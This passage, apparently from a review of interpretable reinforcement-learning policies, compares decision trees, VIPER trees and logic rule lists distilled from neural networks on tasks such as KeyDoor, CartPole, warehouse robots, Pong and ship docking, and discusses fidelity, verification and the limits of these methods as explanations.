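| Prolog rules | 9 | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 |
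| Ordinary tree, relational inputs | 17 | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| VIPER tree, relational inputs | 14 | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.979 |
| Ordinary tree, coordinates | 359 | 0 | 0.612 | 0 |
| VIPER tree, coordinates | 387 | 0 | 0.505 | 0 |
| Network | – | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 |

A test such as "the agent's column is at least 5" describes a different situation when the grid changes size, which explains the zeros. But the trees with relational inputs transferred about as well as the rules, so the experiment shows that relational inputs help, but not that logical rules do. Garrido-Merchán draws the same conclusion. One of the relational inputs comes from a shortest-path search around walls and locked doors. It gives the next step towards the key, the door and the goal, which leaves the policy little to learn. The coordinate trees had no such input, and they did poorly even on the grid size they were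 trained on.

Logic probably does account for some of the brevity. A rule with a variable for the action can cover "turn left", "turn right" and "go forward" at once, while a tree needs a leaf for each. Fully separating the two effects would also require giving the rule learner coordinates, which the study did not do.

The inputs in CartPole and Acrobot are physical quantities such as angles and speeds, so there are no objects for a rule's variables to refer to. On CartPole, the rule lists did worse than both kinds of tree in all 15 seeds, trailing the ordinary tree by 78.5 points on average and the VIPER tree by 76.2. On Acrobot, the gaps were about 15 and 14 points. Because the PPO networks had no Q-function, the VIPER version weighted states by how strongly the network preferred its first-choice action to its second.

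Inputs also affect this comparison. The averages cover lists at six levels of detail, the coarsest with only one threshold per variable, while the trees chose their own thresholds. The most detailed CartPole lists scored about 480 out of 500, so no tree could beat them by much more than 20 points. Garrido-Merchán tried thresholds of the kind a tree would choose, and on average they did not close the gap, but those thresholds were fixed in advance, whereas a tree can pick a new one at every node.

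### Slanted boundaries

A threshold rule tests one variable at a time, but a network can base a decision on a weighted sum. Suppose $x$ and $y$ lie between 0 and 1 and the network pushes right when $x + y \ge 1$. If a rule list divides each variable into $B$ equal ranges, it must give a single action to each of the $B^2$ cells. The boundary cuts $B$ cells in half, so the list is wrong in at least $1/(2B)$ of the square. Reducing this to 1% requires $B = 50$.

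Garrido-Merchán proves that the error cannot shrink faster than $1/B$ and that, with $d$ variables, the number of cells along a slanted boundary grows roughly as $B^{d-1}$. At $B=50$, that is about 125,000 cells for four variables and 800 billion for eight.

The paper presents this as a lower bound on the number of rules, but the proof counts cells, and one rule can cover many cells. If the example is given two more variables that don't affect the decision, the boundary still counts as slanted and now crosses about 125,000 cells, but about 50 rules are enough because they can omit the extra variables. The number of rules may well grow exponentially when every variable matters, but this proof does not establish that. The lists in the experiments had up to about 120 rules on CartPole and 300 on LunarLander.

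The difficulty also depends on the student's form. The linear policy for MountainCar expresses its slanted boundaries with a few weights, and a tree that tests weighted sums could do the same.

### Rules learned from recorded behaviour

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) extract rules using only recordings of states and actions. People supply the predicates, and a program called ILASP searches for the shortest set of logical rules that accounts for the recorded actions. In one task, two robots deliver shelves in a warehouse. One learned rule is that a robot moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a shelf marked for delivery is at most one cell to the north.

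Veronese and colleagues propose four metrics for such rules. Overlap here means the number of items two sets share, divided by the number that appear in either:

| Metric | What it measures | Result in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Activation rate | When the agent takes an action, how often the rules also derive it | Rose from about 8% to almost 30% during training |
| Feature coverage | The share of the rules' conditions that use a given predicate | The predicate for marked shelves became more prominent |
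| Syntactic distance | 1 minus the overlap between the conditions in two sets of rules | Did not fall much between the two robots |
| Semantic distance | 1 minus the overlap between the actions that two sets of rules derive in the same state | Fell for most actions as the robots trained |

The distances kept changing after the robots' reward had levelled off, so the metrics can detect changes in behaviour that a reward curve does not show. When Veronese and colleagues applied the rules to larger warehouses, the activation rate fell for most actions but stayed fairly high for loading a shelf.

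A high activation rate is easier to achieve than high fidelity. These rules are unordered, so they can derive several actions in one state, and extra actions don't lower the rate. Rules that derived every action in every state would get a perfect score. Yet the rate never exceeded about 30%, so someone who used these rules to predict a robot's next action would usually be wrong. (Veronese and colleagues define the overall rate as a sum over actions, in which case a perfect score for four actions would be 400%.)

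The rates were lowest for moving and turning. Veronese and colleagues attribute this to the many ways a robot can combine these actions, such as turning left three times instead of right once. A missing predicate may be another cause. If "north" refers to the map, no predicate represents which way the robot is facing, so the rules cannot express whether moving forward will bring it closer to the shelf.

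### From the student back to the network

A person who can simulate a student can predict the network's action in any state where the student and the network agree. If they agree in 90% of states and disagreements are independent, the person has about a 35% chance of predicting ten actions in a row. The rules don't show where the student and the network disagree. In a task as small as KeyDoor, a program can list every disagreement, and the rules plus that list describe the network's behaviour exactly. In larger tasks, people have to check a sample of states, which may miss the rare ones that matter most for safety.

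Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree from a network that played a simplified version of Pong. Both the tree and the network played perfectly in tests. They then used a verification program and found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the tree's paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The network did not make this mistake. They added a test at the top of the tree and proved that the repaired tree never loses, but the proof does not cover the network, which may have other flaws.

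Even complete agreement between the student and the network would not make the network simulatable in Lipton's sense, because a person would be carrying out the student's calculations, not the network's. The student's decomposability does not carry over either, since a tree can test whether the pole is tipping to the right even if no unit in the network represents that fact. The student is a post-hoc explanation of the network, and its accuracy as an explanation depends on its fidelity.

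These limits do not matter if the student tree or rule list replaces the network, because reading or verifying it then gives direct evidence about the deployed policy. The student may earn less reward than the network, though. On a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues' tree earned 4,014 compared with the network's 4,189, and with 9,757 nodes it was hardly readable.

Imitating a network may be unnecessary for this use. In *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) point out that a tree can perform much worse than the network it copies, or be needlessly large because it reproduces intricate behaviour that adds no reward. They instead train a policy that receives a small penalty for each test it makes before acting, then convert this policy exactly into a tree. In a task about making items in the right order, their best trees achieved the optimal reward with an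 average depth of 3.9, compared with 5.7 to 6.0 for VIPER.

In another task, a driver can take a slow lane or faster lanes with potholes. When Topin and colleagues limited the depth of the trees, VIPER did badly because it trained trees to copy an expert that steered around the potholes, and those trees were too shallow to record where the potholes were. The directly trained trees stayed in the slow lane and earned more reward. However, a tree that stays in the slow lane would be wrong as an account of what the expert does.

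Editing the rules creates the same conflict. When Garrido-Merchán's program edited the rules from the partly trained networks, they became better policies but slightly worse explanations of the networks, with disagreement rising from 29% to 32%.

In Gjærum and colleagues' ship-docking system, the network controls the ship and the tree only explains the network's commands. On average, the tree's commands differ from the network's by 8% to 9% of each thruster's range, and the largest errors usually occur far from the harbour. For one thruster, the average error is 16 kilonewtons, so an explanation could attribute a force of 40 kilonewtons to the distance from the berth when the network had commanded 56. Since both policies run at every step, the system could compare their commands and withhold the explanation when they differ too much.
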